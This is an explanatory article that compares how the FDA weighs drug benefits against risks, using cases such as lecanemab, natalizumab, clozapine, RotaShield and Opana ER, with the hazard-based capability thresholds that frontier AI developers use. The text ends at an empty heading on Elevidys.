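# Weighing benefits against risks in drug approval and in AI capability thresholds

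## What is the difference between weighing benefits against risks and judging danger alone?

Benefit-risk assessment is a judgment of whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks, taking into account the uncertainty about both. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it to decide whether a company may sell a medicine in the United States. The agency can approve a drug with life-threatening side effects if the disease is serious enough and the drug does enough good.

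Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have mostly judged danger alone rather than weighing it against benefits. They run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would help someone cause grave harm, such as guide the making of a biological weapon or break into a defended computer network. In one test, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses as evidence, AI agents try to work through a 32-step attack on a corporate network built for the test. If a model shows enough ability of this kind, the developer's policy usually calls for stronger safeguards, however useful the model is.

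### Hazard, risk, benefit and uncertainty

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. A risk is the chance that the harm will happen, combined with how bad it would be. The European Environment Agency uses acid as an example. Acid is a hazard because it can burn skin, but it poses a risk only to people who come into contact with it. If the acid is heavily diluted, touching it carries very little risk, even though acid is still a hazard.

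Some bodies deliberately assess only the hazard. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, judges how strong the evidence is that a substance or occupation can cause cancer at all. It identifies hazards even where the risk looks low, because many people may be exposed to a substance at low levels and many populations' exposure is unknown (IARC, 2019). In 2019 the agency changed the title of the series containing these judgments from "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

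Writers on AI use these terms less precisely. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises AI papers for often using hazard, risk and threat interchangeably. Even "risk" has two official definitions, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects, so benefits count as part of risk. The Guide 51 definition is the useful one for comparing drugs with AI because it covers only harm, which keeps risks separate from benefits.

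A benefit is a good effect that matters to the people who get it. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance document for drug makers, gives longer survival, slower disease progression and symptom relief as examples. The law requires substantial evidence that a drug does what its maker claims, so hoped-for effects don't count. Nobody has drawn up a comparable list for AI models, and doing so would be hard because people use the same model for many unrelated purposes. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call it extremely challenging to weigh benefits such as scientific advances against harm from discrimination or disinformation.

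Uncertainty is what the assessors do not know about the benefits and risks. It differs from risk. A fair coin has a known 50% risk of landing tails, but if the coin is bent, the size of that risk is uncertain. The FDA treats some uncertainty as inevitable at the time of approval. Rare side effects may not have appeared yet, and it may not be known whether the drug keeps working for years. The uncertainty is greater with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Because capabilities grow quickly and evidence about their risks comes slowly, acting early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting may leave society exposed.

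### One tablet, three tests

Assessors can judge a dangerous product by its hazard alone (can it do harm?), by its risk alone (how likely is the harm, and how bad?), or by its benefit and risk together (does the benefit justify the risk?). These approaches can give very different answers about the same product, as a hypothetical tablet shows.

Suppose the tablet causes fatal liver failure in 4 of every 10,000 people who take it, and a regulator who looks only at risk has set a limit of 10 deaths per 10,000 users. The tablet can end a common cold a day early. It can also treat a severe blood infection, reducing deaths from the infection to 200 per 10,000 patients, compared with 300 under the best existing treatment. Doubling the dose for the infection would cut infection deaths to 120 but raise deaths from liver failure to 20.

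| Use of the tablet | Hazard alone | Risk alone (limit: 10 deaths) | Benefit-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cold | Fails: it can kill | Passes: 4 deaths | Fails: 4 deaths to shorten a cold by a day |
| Blood infection | Fails: it can kill | Passes: 4 deaths | Passes: 100 deaths averted, 4 caused |
| Blood infection, double dose | Fails: it can kill | Fails: 20 deaths | Passes: 180 deaths averted, 20 caused |

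The hazard verdict is the same in every row because it does not depend on dose, use or frequency. Even a tablet that killed one person in ten million would fail. Hazard is therefore a crude basis for a final decision but a much better one for an early warning, since assessors need to know only whether the tablet can cause harm, and they can learn that before anyone knows how many people will take it.

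Judging risk alone and weighing benefits against risks lead to different decisions in two cases. A regulator who looked only at risk would approve the cold remedy, even though ending a cold a day sooner is not worth anyone's life. The same regulator would reject the double dose, even though it would leave 160 more patients alive than the existing treatment does.

Benefit-risk verdicts also depend on things outside the product, such as which other treatments are available. If a competitor launches a medicine that reduces infection deaths to 200 and does not harm the liver, the tablet at its ordinary dose no longer has any advantage, though its risk is still the same 4 deaths. The FDA is less tolerant of serious risks when patients already have many safer treatments.

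Real assessors would not know that the true rate is 4 in 10,000 and would have to estimate it from a trial. If 3,000 people took the tablet in that trial, there would be about a 30% chance that none of them died of liver failure, and a trial without such deaths could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 10 in 10,000. This makes the decision hard for the regulator who looks at risk alone, because 10 is exactly the limit. For the blood infection, the uncertainty hardly matters because even 10 deaths are few compared with 100 averted, but it would matter a great deal if the tablet averted only 8. The FDA similarly may accept more uncertainty about a drug for a serious disease with unmet needs than about one for a mild condition with other treatments.

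Choosing the limit of 10 can itself involve weighing benefits, which makes the two tests less different. Regulators in several industries use such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues, who collect these figures, say benefits are the key consideration in choosing the acceptable level, with greater benefits justifying a looser limit. Few regulators seem to have worked out this trade-off systematically, and most copied their limits from other industries or countries. A regulator who judges by risk alone may therefore have already counted benefits once for a whole class of activities, whereas in benefit-risk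 assessment the regulator counts them again for each product and each use.

The tablet's 4 deaths come from multiplying 10,000 users by a probability of 0.0004 and by one death each, and similar arithmetic works for AI. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. Then they subtract the harm that attackers would have done without AI. They also adjust for how the developer releases the model. They set harm under public online access at 1. Limiting access to vetted users lowers that figure, and publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone can copy, modify and run) can raise it. A model with the same abilities can therefore pose quite different risks depending on its release, much as an acid does at different dilutions.

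The inputs are hard to get. Anterola and colleagues present their own numbers for cyberattacks as illustrations, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support any number. Ability is easier to measure than risk, which partly explains why AI developers rely on capability thresholds, levels of hazardous ability at which a developer must act, usually by adding safeguards. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting these thresholds mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave less thought to how likely that was. Such a threshold is closer to the table's hazard column than to its risk column. Not all developers word their thresholds this way, however. OpenAI defines its cyberattack thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, so a model could cross an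 OpenAI threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

### Triggers and release tests

"Fails" in the table could mean that the tablet may not be sold, or only that its maker must address the liver damage. In the first case, the tablet has failed a release test, the standard that determines whether a product may be released. In the second, the liver damage is a trigger, a finding that creates a duty such as adding safeguards or running more tests. Much of the dispute about AI thresholds comes from confusing triggers with release tests.

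IARC holds that identifying a cancer hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", but it leaves the choice of action to governments and makes no recommendations about regulation. Drug approval instead determines whether a company can sell a drug. Because every drug can have adverse effects, the FDA takes proof of safety to mean proof that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA also uses triggers, since a signal of a serious risk can lead it to require a further study once the drug is on the market.

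Crossing a capability threshold usually triggers further action. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds as signs that a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, heightened safeguards. The developer may still release the model once adequate safeguards are in place. Ziosi and colleagues note that some developers instead use thresholds as "tripwires" that lead to outcomes such as not releasing the model or stopping its development. They give Meta's 2025 policy as an example and distinguish it from the policies of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose thresholds require specific safeguards.

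A capability threshold is therefore closer to the discovery that the tablet can damage the liver than to drug approval. Comparing it with approval is misleading if it leads us to conclude that drug regulators weigh benefits while AI developers forbid whatever is dangerous. Suppose that, after the discovery, the maker must arrange regular blood tests, which catch enough cases early to cut deaths from 4 to 1. This duty applies however good the tablet is. Someone still has to decide whether doctors may prescribe it, and the standard for that decision may or may not include the tablet's benefits.

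The distinction between a trigger for safeguards and a release test disappears when the duty to have safeguards is strict and they do not exist, or cost so much that nobody will build them. The product then stays off the market without anyone having looked at its benefits. Koessler and colleagues class capability thresholds among the criteria for accepting risk, since a developer may proceed only if the model stays below the threshold or has adequate safeguards. The objection that thresholds ignore benefits is strongest in this case, and much weaker where safeguards are cheap and effective, because users then get most of the benefits anyway.

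AI developers have set their own standards for release decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated that promise. As worded, this is a test of risk alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead requires regular Risk Reports with a "risk-benefit determination", in which the company explains whether, and if so why, it believes that benefits justify the risks it has identified. At least one AI regime now takes benefits into account, but Anthropic is weighing its own product, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, whereas the FDA weighs products that other people want to sell.

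A duty to add safeguards can apply regardless of a model's benefits. Whether and how AI governance should formally weigh those benefits in release decisions is still an open question. The FDA's example does not settle it, because most of a drug's harm falls on patients who took it hoping to get better, while the victims of a cyberattack planned with an AI model may never have used one.

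## How does the FDA decide that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks?

No company may sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval. Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lists the grounds on which the agency must refuse it. The FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, if the safety testing was inadequate, or if there is a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its maker claims. If none of these grounds applies, and nothing is wrong with the manufacturing, labelling or patent information, the FDA must approve the drug.

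The company bears the burden of proof. If nobody knows whether a drug is safe, the FDA has to turn it down. The company must also explain in its application why the benefits exceed the risks under the conditions stated on the label. Those conditions matter because the FDA judges a drug only for a specific indication, meaning the disease and group of patients for which the company wants to sell it.

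None of the grounds for refusal mentions weighing benefits against risks. That test comes from the FDA's reading of the word "safe".

Drugmakers have had to prove that their drugs are effective since 1962, according to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw. They need substantial evidence, which means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. A controlled trial compares patients on the drug with similar patients who get something else, often a placebo. The FDA long expected two such trials, although by statute it can also accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence".

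The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks only after the drug has been shown to work. A drug without a proven effect fails even if it is harmless and patients want it, and the FDA notes in its 2023 guidance that data on patients' preferences cannot make up for missing evidence of effectiveness. Once a drug has been shown to work, the FDA can consider doubt about how large the benefit is as part of the weighing.

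In 2012 Congress amended section 505(d) to require a "structured risk-benefit assessment framework" for new drugs, aiming to make decisions more consistent and easier to explain. The framework changes how reviewers set out their reasoning, but under the statute it does not alter the criteria for approval.

### The Benefit-Risk Framework

The FDA's answer was a table, the Benefit-Risk Framework, which reviewers fill in for each new drug. It has four rows that feed into a final conclusion:

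- **Analysis of condition:** what the disease does to patients, how severe it is and which of its effects matter most to them.
- **Current treatment options:** how well existing treatments work, how safe they are and which patients they fail. Reviewers also count treatments without drugs and drugs that doctors prescribe for uses not on the label.
- **Benefit:** how large the effect is, how long it lasts, who gets it, and whether the trial measured something that patients care about.
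- **Risk and risk management:** how severe, frequent and reversible the side effects are, how sure reviewers are that the drug causes them, and whether doctors can predict or prevent them.

Each row has one column for evidence and uncertainties and another for conclusions and reasons, so a reader can accept the evidence but dispute the FDA's conclusions. The final part, the conclusions regarding benefit-risk, combines the rows. In it, reviewers consider, for example, whether the patients in most danger are also those who benefit most, and whether harms come early while benefits take years. They also decide whether the balance is favourable only with certain measures, such as a boxed warning (the most prominent safety warning on a US label) or a REMS (a special safety programme).

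The first two rows cover what the FDA calls the therapeutic context, which can change the decision, as it did for the hypothetical tablet. The agency also tolerates less risk from preventive medicines, because the people who take them may be healthy.

A serious risk does not always prevent a drug's approval. The company may be able to show that a lower dose keeps most of the benefit, or that one group of patients benefits enough to justify the risk even though patients in general do not. It also helps if patients can tell early whether the drug is working, because those who don't benefit can stop taking it before they face much of the risk.

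Uncertainty can enter every row. For example, trial participants may be healthier than the patients who will later take the drug, or a safety measure may never have been properly tested. Careful trial design removes some of this uncertainty. The FDA accepts smaller trials for serious rare diseases, which have too few patients for large ones, but it still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness.

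Patients can also supply evidence, called patient experience data, about how a disease and its treatment affect their lives and which trade-offs they would make. In a patient preference study, for example, researchers might ask people how much extra risk they would accept for a given improvement. The FDA considers these studies most useful when the risks are large relative to the benefit, or when patients are likely to value benefits differently from their doctors.

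The FDA decides for the whole group of patients named in the drug's indication. If a drug would do that group more harm than good, and nobody can identify in advance the few who would benefit, the agency refuses to approve it even if some patients would accept the risk. It sometimes also considers effects on people other than the patients. For opioid painkillers, it counts the risks of misuse and accidental exposure among people who were never prescribed the drug, and for vaccines, it considers the spread of disease.

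### Lecanemab, row by row

Lecanemab, which the company Eisai sells as Leqembi, is an antibody against amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In January 2023 the FDA gave it accelerated approval because it removed amyloid, and the agency thought this reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Eisai then had to confirm that benefit. The FDA's *Approval Package* (2023) records how reviewers weighed the results before granting traditional approval that July.

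The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,795 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's, at 235 centres in 13 countries. Half received lecanemab by infusion every two weeks for 18 months and half received a placebo. Clinicians scored them on a scale from 0 to 18 that covers memory, judgment and everyday functioning, with higher scores meaning worse disease. Sorted into the framework, the main findings look like this:

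| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | About 6.7 million Americans aged 65 or over have Alzheimer's dementia. Average survival after that diagnosis is 4 to 8 years. | The disease is serious, progressive and ultimately fatal. |
| Current treatment options | Older drugs have modest effects, and it is unclear whether they slow the underlying damage. | Patients urgently need drugs that change the course of the disease. |
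| Benefit | Scores worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27% (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67 points). | The slowing is meaningful to patients, and other measures of thinking and daily life support it. |
| Risk and risk management | Brain swelling: 13% on lecanemab, 2% on placebo. Small bleeds: 17% and 9%. Symptoms from either: 3% and 0.2%. Haemorrhages over 1 cm: 0.7% and 0.1%. | Doctors can manage the risk with a boxed warning, genetic testing and brain scans. A REMS is unnecessary. |
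| Conclusions regarding benefit-risk | Some patients face higher risks, and long-term safety is uncertain. | The benefits outweigh the risks. Eisai must run further safety studies. |

Six people on lecanemab and seven on placebo died during the 18-month trial. Nine more died in an extension in which everyone received lecanemab, and the FDA could not rule out that the drug contributed to three of those deaths. With no placebo group for comparison, nobody could tell how many such deaths would have occurred without the drug.

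### What the framework leaves to judgment

The FDA describes benefit-risk assessment as inevitably a "qualitative, subjective judgment", and lecanemab shows why. For every 1,000 patients treated for 18 months, the trial's rates imply about 109 extra cases of brain swelling, 30 extra patients with symptoms from swelling or bleeding, and 5 or 6 extra large haemorrhages, though the last figure is uncertain because it is based on only seven haemorrhages. The average treated patient declines by 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale. The harms and benefits have no common unit, and the FDA's framework has no rule for converting one into the other. Companies may submit calculations that combine them, but the FDA treats the results as one input among several.

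Even the size of the benefit was open to interpretation. The reviewers argued that half a point, the smallest change in any one area of the scale, is enough for patients and carers to notice. They acknowledged that a half-point change in one person is different from a half-point average across a group, where some patients gain more and others less. Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, translated the result into a delay of about 5.3 months over the 18 months and called that clearly meaningful. The FDA's statistician, Tristan Massie, agreed that the trial confirmed a benefit but warned against overinterpreting the figure in months.

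The hardest decision concerned people with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE ε4, who make up about 15% of Alzheimer's patients. They showed no benefit from lecanemab on the trial's main scale, and brain scans showed swelling or bleeding in 45% of those who took it, compared with 22% of those on placebo. Of those who took it, 9% had swelling with symptoms, compared with 1% of lecanemab patients without the variant.

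The FDA kept this group in the indication because it was small (136 people on lecanemab and 132 on placebo in the main analysis), other measures tended to favour the drug, and there was no known biological reason for the drug not to work in them. A committee of outside advisers voted 6–0 that the trial confirmed lecanemab's benefit, and its consensus was that the benefits still outweighed the risks for this group too. These arguments are reasonable, but a reviewer who wanted proof of benefit in each subgroup, especially the one at greatest risk, could have excluded the group on the same evidence.

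A patient preference study could have helped by measuring how much bleeding risk patients would accept for a slower decline. Krudys's checklist records patient-reported results from the trial and meetings with patient representatives, but no preference study, so the FDA seems not to have had this measurement.

Reviewers also had to judge whether the safeguards would work. The July 2023 label called for brain scans before the fifth, seventh and fourteenth infusions, which made sense because most swelling appeared early. But two of the three deaths that worried the FDA were of women who fell ill within about a week of their third infusion, before the first of those scans was due. Both had two copies of ApoE ε4, and both had reported headaches after earlier infusions and continued treatment. One also received a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke, so the cause of her bleeding is uncertain.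 In such cases, safety depends on a doctor ordering an extra scan when a patient reports a headache. The label advised doctors to evaluate such symptoms. The FDA also expected most prescribers to be specialists in memory disorders, and this was part of its case for not requiring a REMS.

### Reassessment after approval

When important new information arrives after approval, the FDA can work through the framework again and change the label, add or remove a REMS, order more studies or, rarely, take the drug off the market. The law allows it to withdraw approval after a hearing if new evidence means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe, so the company cannot simply rely on the original decision. If there is an imminent hazard to public health, the government can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

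The FDA first approved lecanemab in January 2023 and changed its label that July. In between, it learned of trial data showing more severe swelling and bleeding in patients with two copies of ApoE ε4, and large haemorrhages in patients with other risk factors, such as taking anticoagulants. The new label carried a boxed warning about these dangers, including fatal haemorrhages, and advised genetic testing before treatment, though doctors could still treat patients who declined the test.

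The agency also ordered three studies: a registry that follows patients in ordinary care, a comparison of treated and untreated patients using insurance or medical records, and a randomised trial that includes people with two copies of the variant. The final reports on the trial and the records study are due in 2030, and the registry's is due in January 2036. Many patients will therefore have taken lecanemab before the FDA has the results.

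### Changes to the proof of benefit in 2026

In March 2026 the FDA still listed the October 2023 version of its guidance on benefit-risk assessment. The larger change that year concerned how much proof of effectiveness a company needs before the FDA weighs benefits against risks. In June the agency published a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Two trials had been the default and one trial the exception, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Under the draft, one trial with confirmatory evidence becomes the default. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that companies relying on one trial will generally have to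 show either that it is "highly persuasive" or that the confirmatory evidence is "strong". The law firm McGuireWoods points out that the statutory standard stays the same.

By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in a single trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both of two independent trials. A single trial can meet that stricter standard if its result is strong enough. In the analysis designed for the FDA, which left out some patients from sites where the pandemic had interrupted treatment, lecanemab's advantage was so large that a useless drug would match it only about once in 5,000 trials. But a second trial also protects against mistakes in how researchers ran the first, and no statistical test on the first trial's data can fully replace that protection. Fewer trials may also mean fewer participants, which makes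 rare side effects harder to detect, so a policy aimed at the benefit row could also add uncertainty to the risk row.

In February 2026 the FDA issued another draft guidance, on a "plausible mechanism" pathway for ultra-rare diseases. BioWorld's *New FDA guidance details 'plausible mechanism' pathway* (2026) reports that the guidance is meant to help developers produce evidence of safety and effectiveness when there are too few patients for a randomised trial.

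## How much harm will the FDA accept from a drug?

The FDA has no fixed limit on the harm a drug may do. It lets doctors prescribe a multiple sclerosis drug that gives some patients a usually fatal brain infection, and a schizophrenia drug that can wipe out the white blood cells that fight infection. Yet it asked a company to stop selling a painkiller that met its standards for approval, because people were injecting it and catching HIV. These cases show more clearly than lecanemab how much harm the agency will accept and what leads it to refuse.

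### Natalizumab: a brain infection in about 1 patient in 1,000

In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. Many patients have relapses, when symptoms suddenly appear or get worse. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is a monthly infusion for MS. In *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk*, Temple (2014), a senior FDA official, reports that it cut the yearly relapse rate by about 68% compared with placebo, and by about 55% when added to interferon, an older treatment. Temple also reports strong effects on disability. MS patients had only two other treatments at the time, and the FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004 after seeing one year of data.

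In February 2005 the FDA learned that two patients who had taken natalizumab with interferon for more than two years had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). This brain infection, which is usually fatal, occurs when a virus that most people carry without harm becomes active. The drug's maker, Biogen Idec, suspended sales and trials and re-examined its trial patients. It found one more case, in a patient with Crohn's disease, which made about 3 cases among 3,000 people.

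The three cases imply a rate of 1 in 1,000, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 3 per 1,000. Few patients had taken the drug for much longer than two years, so the risk might also rise with longer use. Before an advisory meeting in March 2006, FDA staff wrote that it was "unclear for which patients the risk-benefit profile would be acceptable", according to Psychiatric Times.

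The 12 advisers nevertheless voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back. They had heard from patients who knew that the drug could kill them and wanted it anyway. Five advisers opposed making it a first treatment. Sales resumed that June, with a boxed warning and a restricted distribution programme. Patients had to have a relapsing form of MS, take no other MS drugs and, in general, have tried another treatment without success. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* noted that this wording still allowed doctors to prescribe it first. Temple's explanation for the decision is that the benefit at two years was well established and there were few alternatives.

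The risk did climb. In 2008 two European patients developed PML while taking natalizumab alone, so avoiding other MS drugs did not remove the danger. The FDA's *Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri) Information* (2008) announced a change to the label but no new suspension. By September 2013 there had been 401 cases. By then doctors could test patients' blood for antibodies to the virus, and Temple gives these rates of PML for people who had them:

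| Time on natalizumab | Never took immune-suppressing drugs before | Took them before |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | Under 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 25–48 months | 3 in 1,000 | 13 in 1,000 |
| 49–72 months | 7 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |

For patients without the antibodies, Biogen's *Safety considerations* puts the rate of PML at 1 in 10,000. The risk varies more than a hundredfold between patients, so an average of 1 in 1,000 would mislead nearly all of them. The blood test lets low-risk patients keep benefiting from the drug while others stop in time or choose a different one. In the United States, the incidence of PML rose from 2009 to 2015 and then held steady until 2023, according to Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024). The researchers think that sorting patients better by risk, which began in 2016, helped. That is plausible, though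 newer MS drugs also gave high-risk patients alternatives.

### How a REMS works

Natalizumab's distribution programme, TOUCH, became a formal risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) in 2011. When the FDA thinks a label alone would not keep a drug's benefits above its risks, it requires the manufacturer to run a REMS. Natalizumab's REMS includes a guide for patients, "elements to assure safe use" (the conditions that doctors, pharmacies and patients must meet), a system for implementing those conditions, and a timetable for reporting to the FDA.

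Under the 2006 rules, only registered doctors, infusion centres and pharmacies could handle natalizumab, and only enrolled patients could receive it. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, each patient had a brain scan before the first infusion so that doctors could later tell PML from a worsening of MS. Doctors then examined the patient after three months, after six months and every six months after that, and reported the results to Biogen. Some AI developers similarly restrict certain models to vetted users, but the natalizumab rules also kept every patient under observation.

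Clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, had a stricter REMS because its main danger can develop within weeks. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024) sets out how it was meant to work:

1. Doctors and pharmacy staff complete training on the risk and obtain certification.
2. The doctor enrols the patient in a registry and orders a blood test before treatment starts.
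3. The patient has a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and every month after that.
4. The doctor sends the results to the REMS. If the count of white cells is too low, the doctor must either stop treatment or state that it should continue despite the danger.
5. The pharmacy checks with the REMS before handing over more tablets, and without an authorisation it may not dispense them.

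The fifth step makes the programme enforceable. Under the REMS, patients can't get clozapine until somebody reports a blood test, whereas a label can only recommend one. The fourth step allows the drug for a patient who is so ill without it that the doctor thinks the danger is worth accepting.

Registries also produce evidence. The clozapine registry showed that the danger rises steeply in the first two months of treatment, peaks in the third and then falls, but never to zero. The US figures on PML come from TOUCH. A drug with a REMS can thus reach patients while its risk is still uncertain, and data from the programme then reduce that uncertainty.

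### Clozapine: when the safeguard becomes a burden

The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 for people with schizophrenia who had not improved on other drugs, and it is still the only drug approved for them. In the main trial, 30% of patients improved substantially within six weeks on clozapine, compared with 4% on another antipsychotic. A later trial compared clozapine with olanzapine in 956 people at high risk of suicide. Over two years, 24% of the clozapine group attempted suicide or were hospitalized because of imminent suicide risk, compared with 32% of the olanzapine group.

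The drug can cause severe neutropenia, a near-total loss of neutrophils, the white blood cells that protect against infection. At approval, the estimated risk was 1.3% in the first year. Of the 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, before regular blood tests were common, 35% were fatal. With weekly tests, the share of cases that were fatal had fallen to 3% by 1997.

Multiplying these figures suggests that about 46 of every 10,000 patients would die of neutropenia in their first year without the tests, and about 4 with them. This is a rough estimate because it combines an American rate of neutropenia with a worldwide share of deaths. The trial's results imply that, compared with the older drug, about 2,600 more of those 10,000 patients would improve substantially. Even 46 deaths might have been defensible for people this ill with no other treatment, but the tests prevented most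 of them.

The REMS itself was harder to defend. In 2015 the FDA merged six manufacturers' programmes into one, which had technical faults and long telephone waits. A change of administrator in 2021 caused more problems, and the FDA stopped enforcing parts of the programme because a gap in treatment can be disastrous for someone with schizophrenia. The briefing document at first said that full enforcement could have delayed or stopped treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. The FDA (2024) withdrew that claim in an erratum and reported instead that 64,208 patients had received clozapine through exceptions to the rules.

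Few of the people who might benefit from clozapine were taking it. About 148,000 Americans filled an outpatient prescription in 2023, while between 814,000 and 1.2 million have schizophrenia that resists other treatment. The REMS was only one obstacle. Clozapine has other serious side effects, many doctors are uneasy about prescribing it, and psychiatric care is hard to get. Still, patients and carers told the FDA that the programme sometimes kept them from getting the drug.

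The agency then asked whether the danger had changed since 1989 and whether doctors still needed a REMS to deal with it. It concluded that the danger had not changed. A study of 6,488 patients in the Veterans Affairs health system found severe neutropenia in only 0.4% within a year, but the FDA doubted that this lower rate held for all American patients. But doctors' knowledge had improved, and psychiatric training and most treatment guidelines now cover the risk.

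In two studies of insurance data, new patients had medians of 2.1 and 3.1 blood tests a month in the first six months, when they should have had about four. Even so, few patients died. The Veterans Affairs study attributed two deaths to neutropenia, or about 3 per 10,000 patients, although testing there may have been more thorough than elsewhere.

Psychiatric News (2024) reported that the FDA's advisers voted 14–1 in November 2024 that doctors and pharmacists no longer needed the training in clozapine's REMS programme, and that they also saw no further need to document blood tests through it. In February 2025 the agency stopped expecting anyone to take part, and the programme formally ended on 13 June. The FDA (2025) explained that clozapine's label was now enough to keep the drug's benefits greater than its risk, and that ending the programme should make the drug easier to get. The boxed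 warning and the advice to test patients' blood on the old schedule remain.

The FDA loosened its control of a drug that it considered as dangerous as ever because it had changed its view of how much the safeguard added and how many people the safeguard kept from treatment. The evidence for its new view is decent but incomplete. The studies covered years when the REMS or its predecessors existed, even if only in weakened form. They cannot show how often doctors will order tests now that no pharmacy asks for the result.

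### RotaShield: one risk in two countries

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Within a year doctors were reporting intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another and blocks it. Later estimates centred on about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. In July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and its maker withdrew it that October.

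This risk was about a tenth as frequent as natalizumab's, and American surgeons could treat nearly every case. But the infants were healthy when they got the vaccine, so the FDA would tolerate less risk. Rotavirus also killed only a few dozen American children a year out of about 4 million births, or roughly 0.1 per 10,000. The vaccine might still have prevented more American deaths than it caused, and it would have kept many children out of hospital. For most families, though, it carried a small risk of emergency surgery and protected against an illness that their child would almost certainly survive.

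In poor countries, rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. Suppose it kills 40 of every 10,000 children in one such country, and the vaccine prevents half of those deaths. Vaccinating 10,000 infants would save 20 lives and cause one bowel obstruction. Even if there were no surgeons and every obstruction were fatal, the vaccine would save 20 children for each one it killed.

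RotaShield never came into wide use in those countries. A health minister would have found it hard to offer families a vaccine that Americans had rejected as unsafe, and a scandal could have damaged trust in other vaccines too. These were real concerns, but only a great loss of trust would have outweighed a ratio of 20 to 1, and replacement vaccines did not arrive until the mid-2000s. The American decision, based on the benefits and risks in the United States, probably led to deaths elsewhere, although nobody had shown that the risks outweighed the benefits there.

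### Opana ER: harm from misuse

In 2006 the FDA approved Opana ER, a long-acting form of the opioid oxymorphone, for moderate to severe pain. In 2012 its maker, Endo Pharmaceuticals, changed the tablet to make it harder to snort or inject. The FDA approved the new version but refused to let Endo say that it deterred abuse, because the data did not support the claim.

People who abused the drug then switched from snorting it to injecting it, a more dangerous form of abuse that the safeguard had encouraged. Shared needles spread HIV and hepatitis C, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA requests first opioid removal from market after abuse sparks HIV outbreak* calls this the largest HIV outbreak in Indiana's history. Some users also developed a serious blood disorder.

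In March 2017 the FDA's advisers voted 18–8 that the new tablet's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. In June the FDA (2017) asked Endo to stop selling it and said it would move to withdraw approval if Endo refused. Endo agreed the next month. The agency had never tried to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health effects of abuse.

Opana ER had not become more dangerous for patients who swallowed it as prescribed. The FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said the agency acts when a drug's risks outweigh its benefits "not only for its intended patient population" but also given the potential for misuse. Patients who used Opana ER properly lost access to it because others misused it. They could switch to other opioids, which must have made the decision easier. The announcement gives no numbers for the patients helped or the people infected.

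Most of the people harmed had injected the drug themselves, so the harm came mainly from misuse. But HIV can pass to partners who have never used an opioid, so some of the harm was third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither use the product nor agreed to its risks. A later federal law, the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act, recognises that the FDA may count the misuse of controlled substances as a risk.

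### Elevidys: fatal liver failure and a disputed benefit

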